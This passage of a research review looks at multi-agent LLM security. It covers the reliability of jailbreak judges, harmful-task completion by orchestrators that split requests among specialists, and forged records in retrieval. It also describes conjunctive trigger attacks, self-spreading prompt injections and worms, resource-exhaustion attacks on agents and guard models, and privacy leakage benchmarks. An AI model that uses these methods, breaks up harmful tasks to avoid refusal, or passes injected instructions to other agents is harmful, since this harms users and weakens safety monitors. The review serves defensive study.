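Model judges are the most common choice, and their errors can be large. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several of them with human majority votes on 596 answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged. Together they show how far a judge's count is from the human count:

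$$\frac{\text{answers flagged}}{\text{answers truly harmful}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

A classifier trained for the job had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it counted about 17% too many successes. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If people found 300 harmful answers, the classifier would flag about 350 and the chat model with the lowest recall about 20.

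Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer also reversed the chat models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, and much of that effect came from one sentence of refusal at the start. This could matter a great deal for groups of agents, because the last agent often presents the others' work in a polite summary.

False alarms add up when an attacker gets many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and a test counts the model as broken if any of 100 answers is flagged. If the judge's errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still fail the test 87% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for false alarms by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack that samples many answers from the highest success rate to the lowest.

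The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that a rule-based judge scored as succeeding on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ChatGPT scored the same jailbreak at 64% and 36%. A judge may even refuse to grade, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses an uncensored model wherever the method allows it. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) replaces the single verdict with several simpler tasks, which reduces false alarms but misses more real successes.

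State checks avoid most of these problems, but Ding and colleagues call them "precise but brittle" because someone must write one for each task and the agent may do damage in an unexpected way. They instead gave a model judge a written description of the harmful actions in each task. The judge's agreement with human experts was 0.945 for a single agent and 0.864 for a multi-agent system, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) combines the two methods. About three quarters of its checks inspect the environment by rule, and a model judge handles questions such as whether a forged document looks plausible.

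### The same request to one agent and to several

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave the same harmful requests to a single agent and to 12 arrangements of several agents. The attacker is a user who can only type requests. None of the agents' profiles contains a safety instruction, so any refusal comes from the model's training.

The requests come from three existing benchmarks. BrowserART has 100 tasks for a web browser, including phishing and fraud. The team could use 44 tasks from OS-Harm, which are set on a desktop computer and include harassment and forging identity documents. RedCode-Gen has 160 requests to complete a malicious program, such as ransomware or spyware. The team also ran 42 harmless tasks in the browser, 50 on the desktop and 50 in the programming environment.

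Each run ends in exactly one of four outcomes:

- **Planning refusal:** the system declines while it is still planning.
- **Execution refusal:** the planner hands out the work, but an agent further along declines.
- **Harmful action:** the system takes at least one harmful step but does not finish the task.
- **Harmful task:** the system completes what the user asked for.

In five of the arrangements, including two that vary memory, an orchestrator hands work to specialists that each have only some of the tools. The four browser specialists click, fill in forms, scroll and open pages, while the four coding specialists design, write, review and test. Three simpler arrangements have one executor, which receives a broad goal, a detailed plan, or one action at a time. In the remaining arrangements, which have no orchestrator, specialists work in a fixed chain or in a mesh where any agent can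 delegate to any other.

The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed, in per cent.

| Arrangement | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator, one executor, broad goal | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator, one executor, detailed plan | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator, one executor, stepwise | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator, two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
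| Orchestrator, three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
| Orchestrator, four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| The same four, each seeing its own past reasoning | 32.0 | 21.2 | 13.6 |
| The same four, with shared memory | 33.0 | 23.8 | 9.1 |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |
| Mesh, each seeing its own past reasoning | 11.0 | 19.4 | 15.9 |
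| Mesh with shared memory | 8.0 | 15.0 | 18.2 |

On browser tasks, four specialists completed three times as many harmful tasks as one agent, a gap far too large to be chance. The drop from 10% to 3% with a stepwise executor is less certain, because it is a difference of only seven tasks. If harmful tasks that were started but not finished are also counted, the rates are 24% for one agent, 53% for four specialists, 58% for two specialists and 14% for the stepwise executor.

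Ordinary testing would not have revealed the danger. A single agent completed 92.9% of the harmless browser tasks and four specialists completed 97.6%, so a developer who looked only at those figures would choose the specialists.

In coding, every multi-agent arrangement did worse than the single agent. At the planning stage, the single agent refused 84.4% of requests, while the chain refused 8.1%. Later agents caught some of what the planners let through, refusing 38.8% of requests in the arrangement with three specialists.

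The desktop results are harder to interpret. Each task accounts for 2.3 percentage points, so the rise from 4.5% to 9.1% means the count went from two tasks to four. GPT-4o also completed almost none of the harmless desktop tasks, which suggests that it sometimes avoided harm because it lacked skill, although the harmful tasks were often easier.

Model judges scored the results in all three environments. For coding, GPT-4.1 read the programs without running them, so malware that crashes immediately could count as completed harm. The team fixed 15 scoring errors and made 20 corrections to the scorer. They then checked a tenth of the remaining logs and found and fixed discrepancies in 7% of them. The unchecked logs probably contain similar errors, so differences of a few points mean little.

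### How dividing a task hides its purpose

One browser task is to pose as a supplier and email an employee to get confidential project details. An agent working alone refused. In the system with four specialists, the orchestrator told one specialist what to type in the address, subject and message fields, and another to press send. Each instruction looked like routine office work, and the email went out.

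Each call to a specialist starts a new conversation that contains only the orchestrator's latest instruction. The specialists therefore had no access to the original request, the orchestrator's reasoning or each other's work unless the orchestrator copied them in.

This explains why the specialists complied, but the orchestrator had read the full request. Orchestrators refused 82% to 94% of browser requests at the planning stage when they had a single executor, but only 45% when they had four specialists. Hagag and colleagues attribute the drop to orchestrators with specialists dividing up tasks without assessing their safety, which leaves no agent responsible for judging the whole request. The orchestrators' profiles were also worded differently between arrangements, which may have contributed.

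Specialists with shared memory, which let them see everyone's actions and reasoning, completed 33% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 31% for specialists without it. This suggests that not seeing a task's purpose only partly explains why specialists complete harmful tasks.

Some designs lowered the risk on browser tasks, apparently because an agent that could see the goal kept control of the work. The stepwise orchestrator reconsiders the task after each action, and every agent in the mesh can see the goal and refuse. But the same designs raised the risk on coding tasks. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the coding chain did so badly because engineers normally work by designing, writing, reviewing and testing, so a malicious request looks like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later agents.

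### Do newer models resist?

Hagag and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with five other models. The last column below shows how many of the 12 multi-agent arrangements did more harm than the single agent.

| Model and environment | One agent (%) | Highest of the 12 (%) | Worse than one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, browser | 10.0 | 38.0 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, coding | 9.4 | 42.5 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, desktop | 4.5 | 18.2 | 8 |
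| GPT-5.4, browser | 0.0 | 3.0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, desktop | 11.4 | 15.9 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, browser | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| GPT-5-mini, desktop | 4.5 | 15.9 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, browser | 1.0 | 7.0 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL, browser | 9.0 | 41.0 | 12 |
| Llama 70B, browser | 27.0 | 45.0 | 11 |

The paper concludes that most multi-agent arrangements are more vulnerable than a single agent. The multi-agent arrangement was more vulnerable in 82 of these 132 comparisons, but in only 23 of the 60 that involve GPT-5.4 or GPT-5-mini. Many of the differences for those two models amount to one or two tasks.

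Working alone on the desktop, GPT-5.4 refused more requests at the planning stage than GPT-4o (79.5% against 68.2%) but also completed more harmful tasks (11.4% against 4.5%). It was much better at using a computer, so the requests it accepted were more likely to end in harm.

An agent that refuses a harmful task may still accept the pieces of it. Kothamasu and colleagues split harmful tasks themselves and gave the pieces to a single agent in separate conversations. Even GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, which refused most of the whole tasks, rarely refused the pieces.

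### When the user is honest

Dividing work among agents can also harm an honest user. Working alone, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of Ding and colleagues' harmless-looking tasks. This rose to 92.7% in a multi-agent system, where an orchestrator gave it subtasks.

The 92.7% system used GPT-5 as its orchestrator, so the model changed along with the design. With Claude in both roles, the category results work out to 90.7%, still well above 73.0%. The multi-agent system could also take up to 25 steps, compared with 15 for Claude alone, which may have let it finish more harmful actions.

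Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested two widely used coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An honest user asked 180 questions about invented stories, and the agents searched a store of files for the answers. The researchers added forged records but left the genuine ones in place. Each forgery was older than the record it supposedly corrected and had no catalogue entry, both of which were warning signs. The table shows how many of the 180 answers the forgeries corrupted.

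| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model with weaker sub-agent | Strong model with equally strong sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did damage only when the store contained a forgery and the sub-agent reading it was weaker than the orchestrator. In Claude Code, the strong model noticed the missing catalogue entry in all 180 runs when it read the combined forgeries itself. When the weaker sub-agent read them, its reports mentioned the missing entry in only 96 runs, and the orchestrator still accepted the false answer in 21 of those.

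The paper's title overstates the result. With the combined forgeries, the whole system made 75 errors and its weakest agent made 136, so the orchestrator provided some protection. Strong models working alone also failed against other forgeries, and a simple correction notice fooled the one in Codex on 172 questions. In Claude Code, the researchers removed the orchestrator's file tools to force it to delegate, so it could not open the record and check.

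The agents resisted explicit instructions hidden in the files wherever the team tested them, but they treated false records as true, and a filter that looks for commands would miss those records. A wrong answer about an invented story harms nobody, and He and colleagues would class it as degraded performance. The same kind of attack would break alignment in the honest-user sense if, for example, the false record gave the wrong account number for a supplier and the assistant sent money to it.

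### Fragments that look harmless apart

Hagag and colleagues' orchestrators split harmful requests without the attacker's help, whereas in a conjunctive attack the attacker splits the attack in advance. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) put a trigger phrase in the user's request and a hidden template in the profile of one outside agent. A client agent cuts the request into segments and sends each to an agent. The attack activates when the segment with the trigger reaches the agent with the template.

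Its chance of success is roughly the product of two probabilities:

$$P_{\text{success}} \approx P_{\text{route}} \times P_{\text{template}}$$

$P_{\text{route}}$ is the chance that the trigger reaches the compromised agent, and $P_{\text{template}}$ is the chance that the template then works. If these are 70% and 80%, the attack succeeds 56% of the time.

The experiment compares four conditions: neither fragment, only the trigger, only the template, and both. The single-fragment controls are needed because a template that is malicious by itself could also produce a high success rate. On three small models, tuning the placement of the fragments and the routing raised average success with both fragments from 23–33% to 60–65%. On GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded 73% of the time with both fragments under the strongest routing bias, and at most 5% of the time with either fragment alone.

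Arif and colleagues write that false activations stay near zero, but their main results include a Mistral-7B system in which the template alone activated the attack half the time, which means it was not harmless on its own. The template and trigger together activated the attack every time, so only half of that success depended on the trigger.

The routing is also simulated. A parameter sets how strongly the trigger attracts the compromised agent, and the attack's optimiser can raise this parameter, although under the threat model the attacker cannot change the router. A real attacker would have to find wording that has this effect on a real router.

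The study counts an attack as successful when the compromised agent prints a reserved marker, so its figures measure activation rather than harm. The attacker controls both the request and an outside agent's profile, so the threat model is a malicious user with an accomplice among the suppliers. To target an honest user, the attacker would need another way to get the trigger into that user's request.

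### How one agent's compromise spreads

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early demonstration that an injected instruction can spread from agent to agent. An agent reads outside content containing a malicious instruction, follows the instruction, and copies it into its message to the next agent, which does the same. The attack can therefore reach an agent that never reads outside content but has access to a tool the attacker wants to use.

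Lee and Tiwari compared self-copying instructions with non-copying ones, under both full and partial message sharing. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that this early work relied on handwritten attacks and direct messages, and did not cover infections that outlast a session. The paper's own attack survives in files that agents later reread, and it spreads between different agent platforms.

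*AgentWorm* (2026) also shows an attack spreading across agent platforms, but predicts that it would spread more slowly outside the laboratory. Real channels carry many other messages that compete for an agent's attention, and some operators restrict which files an agent can write or which commands it can run.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread by persuasion. Six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one had a profile with instructions to promote a cause. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the cause at the end, so an agent that acted on the idea without recording it would not count.

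A cause that called for AI systems to dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes spread more widely. Infections seldom got far when they had to pass through one agent to reach the rest, and a short warning in the agents' profiles stopped almost all of them. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

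One of the harmless causes was whale conservation, and in one run Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began a whale project in the middle of their coding work. The user had asked for software, but a judge looking for harmful content would find nothing wrong.

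## When has an attack exhausted a system's resources?

An attack on a system's resources can end in three ways. The bank's planner and executor may stop and never pay the electricity bill. They may pay the bill but use many times the usual amount of computing. Or they may keep working but do the job worse, for example by paying the bill late.

Stopping the system is denial of service in the ordinary sense. Researchers call it "denial of wallet" when an attacker cheaply triggers work that the victim pays for, even if the service runs normally. Worse performance counts as denial of service only if it breaks a stated requirement, such as a deadline. *OTora* (2026) describes an attack that leaves an agent's answers correct but makes its tasks take more than ten times as long. This counts as denial of service because real agents work within limits on time and cost. For example, a payment that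 takes ten minutes instead of one is a failure if the delay makes it miss the bill's due date, and otherwise only a nuisance.

The operator's settings can change the outcome of an attack. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Billable State* that the same extra work interrupts a task if the session has a spending limit and increases the bill if it doesn't.

For Yang and colleagues, other agents must also lose service, so ordinary delay or a single agent's enormous bill would fall outside their definition.

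### Measuring the extra work

The usual measure is the amplification factor:

$$A = \frac{\text{resources used under attack}}{\text{resources used for the same task without an attack}}$$

"Resources" can mean input tokens, output tokens, calls to models and tools, time or money. A study should record these separately because an attack can raise one and barely affect another.

Input tokens can grow surprisingly fast, because the surrounding software usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every call. If the starting prompt has $P$ tokens and every tool result adds $T$, then $N$ calls process this many input tokens:

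$$NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

If each call resends a 1,000-token prompt and all earlier tool results, at 500 tokens per result, ten calls process 32,500 input tokens in total and twenty calls process 115,000, about 3.5 times as many. In a small test, Zhang, Xia and colleagues added 400 tokens of padding to only the first tool result of a session, and each of the next three model calls carried about 400 extra tokens.

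The factor depends just as much on the denominator. The same team reports a maximum factor of 14,293, but they divide the input tokens of the whole session by those of its first call. By that measure, the ten-call session above would have a factor of 32.5 without any attacker. When the team compared attacked and harmless sessions of four steps each, their most direct attack raised the cost by only 25% with one provider and 31% with another. Fixing the number of steps understates what an attacker can do, since the best way to raise the cost is to keep the agent running longer. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40 and the most expensive harmless one cost 2.5 cents, a factor of 136, although the two had different tasks.

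Researchers also need to record whether the task succeeded. An attack that makes the planner give up after one call has an amplification factor below 1, but the task still fails. An attack can also make the system use far more resources while still producing a correct answer, so checking only the answer would miss it.

### Attacks on a single agent

*Beyond Max Tokens* describes an attack on a single agent by a malicious tool server. The server withholds its real result until the agent has called it several times and included a long piece of text in each call. It then returns the result unchanged, so the agent can finish the task. To the agent, the extra calls look like steps in a legitimate procedure.

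Zhou and colleagues tested this on six models in a simulator. Under attack, the models averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per query. Mistral Large had the largest amplification factor, 658, going from 87 tokens to 57,255. Seed-32B went from 1,298 to 85,037, a factor of 66. It wrote almost 50% more than Mistral Large under attack, but its factor was a tenth of the size because its ordinary runs were longer. Judging what an attack costs therefore requires the token counts as well as the factor.

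Their success rate also combines two events, because a query counts only if the agent took the long route and still answered correctly. With Qwen-3-32B on the ToolBench tasks, 80.5% of queries met both conditions, while the model answered 94.6% correctly with an honest server. The 14-point gap could come from wrong answers or from queries that the attack failed to prolong.

Besides raising the agent's own bill, the attack increased energy use with Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours, and an ordinary workload sharing the same machines lost about half its speed. Safety monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs because the text contained nothing harmful. Limits on tokens and tool calls reduced the cost, but the attack still tended to use as much as the limits allowed.

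Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Clawdrain*, tried a similar attack on a complete installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Their attacker publishes a skill, which is a package of instructions and scripts that users install to teach the agent a new task. The skill makes the agent pass several rounds of bogus verification before it releases the information the user wanted. These are the median results at the most demanding setting, compared with a normal request:

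| Model | Input tokens, normal | Input tokens, attacked | Input factor | Output factor | Cost factor | Expected result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | 4.8 | 14.8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | 15.6 | 5.4 | No |

Claude looks worst affected by output tokens and Gemini by input tokens. The cost follows the input much more closely, because even under attack no model wrote more than about 5,300 tokens. Claude used five times the normal input and still failed to return the expected result, which Dong, Lu and colleagues call a "costly failure". (Its total is less exact than the others, because the software had to compress the conversation partway through.)

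These factors are far below 658 for three reasons. Agents in OpenClaw can run code, and some wrote a short script to produce the long text that the skill required. Even a normal OpenClaw request starts with thousands of tokens of instructions, so the denominator of each factor is large. The factor of 658 also counts only output. The dollar costs in *Clawdrain* are upper bounds, since about 91% of Gemini's attacked input came from a cache, and providers usually charge less for cached text.

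### How messages multiply

A single agent uses more resources as its conversation gets longer. In a group, one message can also cause several agents to write more messages.

Suppose the bank has four agents in a complete graph, and an attacker has compromised one. Every message makes its recipient send one message to each of the other three agents. The compromised agent sends 3 messages in the first round, the three recipients send 9 in the second, and those 9 messages trigger 27 in the third. With $n$ agents and $R$ rounds, the total is:

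$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} (n-1)^r$$

This growth happens only if agents answer every message separately. If they instead read everything that arrived in a round and then send one message to each of the others, four agents can send at most 12 messages per round.

| Round | A reply to every message | One reply per colleague per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 12 |
| 4 | 81 | 12 |
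| 5 | 243 | 12 |
| Total | 363 | 48 |

Agents may also ignore some messages. If a message triggers three more with probability $p$, it leads to $3p$ new messages on average, so the flood keeps growing only if $p$ is above one third. With $p = 0.25$, the expected total is about 9 messages after five rounds and never exceeds 12.

A limit of 100 messages would stop the flood partway through the fourth round, after 39 messages in the first three rounds and 61 in the fourth. If each message uses 500 tokens, all 363 messages would use 181,500 tokens, and a budget of 50,000 tokens would also stop the flood after 100 messages. For a task that normally takes 10 messages, the budget lowers the amplification factor from 36.3 to 10.

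But neither limit reserves any resources for legitimate work. If the agents haven't paid the bill by the hundredth message, the limit stops them before they can, and heavy resource use becomes an outage. A message limit also doesn't restrict length, so 100 messages of 5,000 tokens each would still use half a million tokens. Allowing one message per colleague per round cuts the total from 363 messages to 48 and still lets every agent speak.

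### Attacks that reach several agents

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, tested whether blocking behaviour can spread in this way. They gave a malicious prompt to one randomly chosen agent. Its reply reproduces the prompt, which keeps the agent itself stuck and passes the prompt to its neighbours. If $P_m$ is the prompt and $R_m$ the useless reply, agent $a_b$ is blocked from time $t_m$ when:

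$$a_b^{\,t}(P_m) = R_m \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_m$$

An experiment has to end, so it can only approximate "for all". The definition of the full attack also requires every agent that the first agent can reach, directly or through others, to become blocked after a finite number of steps. This is certain only if every agent obeys the prompt and passes it on, and many agents in the experiments did not.

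In AutoGen systems using GPT-4o-mini, the attack blocked 100% of the agents in groups of three, 84% in groups of five and 79% in groups of ten. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it blocked 70%, 22% and 30%. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

A simpler attack tells agents to repeat their last action and ask others to do the same. When every agent could hear every other, CORBA blocked more agents than this attack in 14 of 24 comparisons, the same number in two and fewer in eight. In chains, cycles, trees, stars and random graphs, CORBA did better in all 20 comparisons, blocking between 57% and 98% of the agents. It peaked fastest in the star, after about four turns. CORBA's self-copying seems to matter most when agents have to relay the attack.

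The experiments are good evidence that blocking can spread, but they don't measure the resources it uses. Zhou, Li and colleagues write that CORBA wastes computing resources, yet they measure its impact by the share of blocked agents and the number of turns to the peak, not by tokens, time or money. Their agents also chatted freely, with no task to complete and no different roles, though agents in a later retest did have different roles. It is therefore unclear how many agents would have to be blocked to stop the bank from paying a bill. The models are also several generations old. A monitor running on GPT-4o intercepted the attack less than a quarter of the time, because the messages looked pointless rather than dangerous.

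CORBA is the only direct evidence that Yang and colleagues cite on availability across agents, but an experiment from June 2026 also seems to fit their definition. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked guard models, which are language models that read what an agent is about to do and allow or block it. The attacker can only plant text in outside content, such as a web page or document. This text imitates the format of a safety analysis, and the guard responds by writing a very long analysis of its own. The attack can succeed even if the guard gives the right verdict, because the agent has to wait for it.

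In tests of guards on their own, the planted text made the analysis 13 to 63 times as long as harmless text of the same length did, across eight models. On one of these guards, six older attacks that try to distract a model with unrelated work made the analysis at most 1.2 times as long.

The team then tested groups of agents built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents. A guard checked the messages between the agents. The factors below compare the guard's response time with and without the attack.

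| Where the planted text entered | Average factor | Highest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 10.3 | 106.0 |
| Message from an agent | 8.0 | 148.2 |
| Shared memory | 3.3 | 27.8 |
| User's instruction | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The highest factor, 148.2, comes from a single check that took 12 minutes instead of about five seconds. The averages are a better guide to what an operator should expect, though they also varied by task. The average factor for token use was 12.3 for healthcare tasks and 1.3 for legal ones.

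In one arrangement, four workers had to take turns using the same guard. One worker with a poisoned document occupied the guard for more than 12 minutes. The other workers waited about two minutes, and their throughput fell by 23.3%. They had not read the document or followed any malicious instruction, so their delay came entirely from sharing the guard.

Interaction between agents could also strengthen the attack, even though agents that rewrote the planted text removed its security vocabulary. When one agent turned the raw text into a table, the guard's analysis grew from 135 characters to 20,425, because the table prompted the guard to examine each entry.

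If a guard has a time limit, the operator must choose whether to allow or block actions it hasn't checked in time. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested both options on a single web agent with ten shopping tasks. Without an attack, the agent completed five tasks. Under attack, it completed six when unchecked actions went ahead after 30 seconds and three when the system blocked them. These differences are only a few tasks, but the problem is clearer in the individual actions. The agent submitted a payment that no guard had approved when unchecked actions were allowed, and the system blocked 34 of 55 actions when they weren't.

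### Can an attacker use up the budget?

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful system of budgets for a single agent with tools. A trusted program, called the host, divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks before the agent starts. Each subtask receives a token budget once, when the subtasks it depends on are complete. The host sets the amount from records of ordinary runs, with a small safety margin. Retrying, restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't increase its budget.

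Every model call passes through a gateway. Before the call, the gateway reserves enough tokens for the request and the longest answer it permits, and afterwards it returns any unused tokens. If the budget cannot cover the reservation, the subtask freezes. The host may then try to rescue it with tokens from a separate recovery pool, which holds 10% of the total. The pool never refills, and a run can have at most three rescue attempts.

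The accounts always have to balance. If $H$ is the total allowance, $S$ the tokens already spent, $F$ those reserved for calls in progress, and $A$ those still available in all the budgets and the recovery pool, then:

$$H = S + F + A$$

None of these amounts can be negative, so spending cannot exceed $H$. This guarantee depends on parts of the system that the attacker must not control. The host and the gateway must be honest, the token counts accurate and the limits on answer length effective. The host also needs a trustworthy record of what the agent has done, because it doesn't rely on the agent's own report that a subtask is complete. For the banking assistant, the host would check the bank's own payment records. If a dishonest supplier ran both the payment tool and those records, the host could approve progress that never happened.

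The experiment tested three attacks on 127 customer-service and practice tasks. One attack inserted long messages into the conversation, another padded a tool's output, and the third made tools report false errors. The table gives the results with Qwen3.8-Flash for each attack at its strongest. The amplification factors are calculated from the reported token counts.

| Condition | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Factor without budgets | Factor with budgets | Change in task success due to budgets |
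|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Inserted messages | 274,700 | 212,800 | 1.5 | 1.2 | Down 14 points |
| Padded tool output | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 5.1 | 1.2 | Down 3 points |
| False errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Up 5 points |

The budgets had almost no downside when nobody attacked, and they greatly reduced the damage from padded output. When the attacker inserted messages, the budgets reduced how much of the bank's money the attacker got, but the agent completed 43% of its tasks, compared with 57% without budgets.

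A strict budget can therefore help an attacker deny service, and the recovery pool prevents only part of the harm. When Chen and colleagues removed the pool, task success averaged 21%, 23% and 31% across all strengths of the three attacks, compared with 76% without an attack. With the pool, the averages were 58%, 64% and 55%.

The attacker may not have to make the agent use up its tokens. Suppose a subtask has 30,000 tokens left, and its next request needs 10,000 for the input and reserves 16,000 for the answer. That request fits, but if a tool result adds 5,000 tokens of padding to the input, the request needs 31,000 and the gateway refuses it before the model processes any of the padding.

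The recovery pool has a similar weakness. Budgets did not lower task success with one, two or three inserted messages, and the 14-point drop appeared only with four. Each run allows three rescue attempts, so the first three messages may have used up one each, leaving none for the fourth. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is right, an attacker who knows the limit only has to insert one more message than the limit. Raising the limit would make the attack harder but require a larger pool.

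Removing the unwanted text before the model reads it again may work better than refusing the request. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared keeping old tool results in full, deleting them and summarising them. On tasks that repeated the important facts at each step, keeping the results in full cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, the agent completed only two with each provider when the results were deleted. With summaries written by fixed rules, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. Such summaries would shorten the unwanted text and leave more of the budget for the task.

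With several agents, the operator also has to decide which budget each reply counts against. If each of the four agents in the message example had its own budget, the compromised agent could send three messages and make the honest agents spend their budgets answering. If all four shared one budget, the compromised agent could use it up. Counting each reply against the agent whose message caused it would discourage both attacks, but it would need a reliable record of which message caused which. It could also penalize the wrong agent, because if an honest planner passed on an instruction from a doctored bill, everything that followed would count against the planner's budget.

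## When has a multi-agent system leaked private information?

A system has leaked private information when a protected item reaches, through some channel, a recipient with no right to it. Suppose the customer asks the bank's assistant to query one charge on her electricity bill, and the planner sends the supplier's agent her whole transaction history. The item is the history, the recipient is the supplier's agent, and the channel is a message between agents. The supplier may still answer the query correctly, in which case the customer would see nothing wrong.

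### When is a message between agents a leak?

That case is easy to judge because the supplier's agent is an outsider. It is harder to say whether the planner leaks anything when it sends the same history to the executor, which works for the same bank.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) uses contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, to decide when a system has leaked private information. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. For example, a customer who mentions an illness when she asks her bank for a payment holiday expects the staff who handle the request to know about it, but not the bank's marketing team.

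AgentLeak turns this into a test. Each scenario has a vault of sensitive fields, $\mathcal{V}$, with a median of 29 fields, and an allowed set, $\mathcal{A}$, of the fields the task needs, with a median of three. Two experts in the relevant field chose the allowed set. A leak occurs when a field outside the allowed set turns up in any channel:

$$\exists\, v \in \mathcal{V} \setminus \mathcal{A},\ \exists\, C_j:\quad sim(v,\ content(C_j)) > \tau$$

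Here $sim$ measures how closely the channel's content matches the field, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The seven channels are the final output, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs, and files the system produces.

The formula has no symbol for the recipient. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) adds one, so its policy specifies what is allowed for each combination of value, channel and recipient. Such a policy can let the planner send an account number to the executor but not to the supplier's agent, even though the channel, a message, is the same in both cases.

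*PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, explains that if an agent has only one partner, the information it shouldn't share is whatever that partner must not see. A test needs at least three parties to check whether agents understand that they may have to tell one colleague something and keep it from another.

El Yagoubi and colleagues also distinguish a policy violation from a breach. An agent that gives another agent more data than the task needs violates data minimisation and makes a later theft easier, but no outsider has seen the data yet. Their benchmark mostly measures this kind of oversharing. A bank that runs both agents in one program and secures its logs might accept the risk, although data protection law may still require it to limit internal sharing.

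### Recognising a secret in text

An evaluator also has to decide whether a text contains the secret. Each of the usual methods is prone to particular errors. The first three examples below are invented, and the last comes from Ogundoyin and Ikram.

| Method | What it checks | An example it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the value appears as written | The balance is £52,310 and the message says "a little over fifty-two thousand". It misses the leak. |
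| Text overlap | How many words the text shares with the secret | The secret is a payment of £40 to Northside Clinic on 3 May. The message has the same words but says Northside Energy. It raises a false alarm. |
| Similarity score | How close the two texts are in meaning, according to a model that turns text into numbers | The PIN is 4417 and the message says 4471. The sentences score as nearly identical, but the PIN is wrong. |
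| Model judge | Whether a language model thinks the text gives the secret away | The secret is that a person has no criminal history. The judge flags rewritten text that touches on the topic without stating the value. |

Exact matching rarely flags harmless text, but it misses most leaks. In AgentLeak's test set, a search for planted markers found 8% of the leaks, and adding patterns for card numbers and similar identifiers raised this to 18%. Patterns can also cause false alarms, for instance when an internal ticket number has the same format as a US social security number. After a model judge was added, the detector found 93.4% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless passages.

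The threshold a judge uses to detect leaks in one study may not suit another. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested their own judge on a sample that contained 32 leaks. It missed six at AgentLeak's threshold of 0.72 and two at 0.50.

### Clean answers, leaking messages

El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work on five models and got 4,979 usable pairs of runs. In each pair, one agent did the task alone, and then a coordinator and a worker did it together.

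| Where the leak appeared | Share of runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Final output, one agent | 43.2 |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2 |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8 |
| Shared memory | 46.7 |
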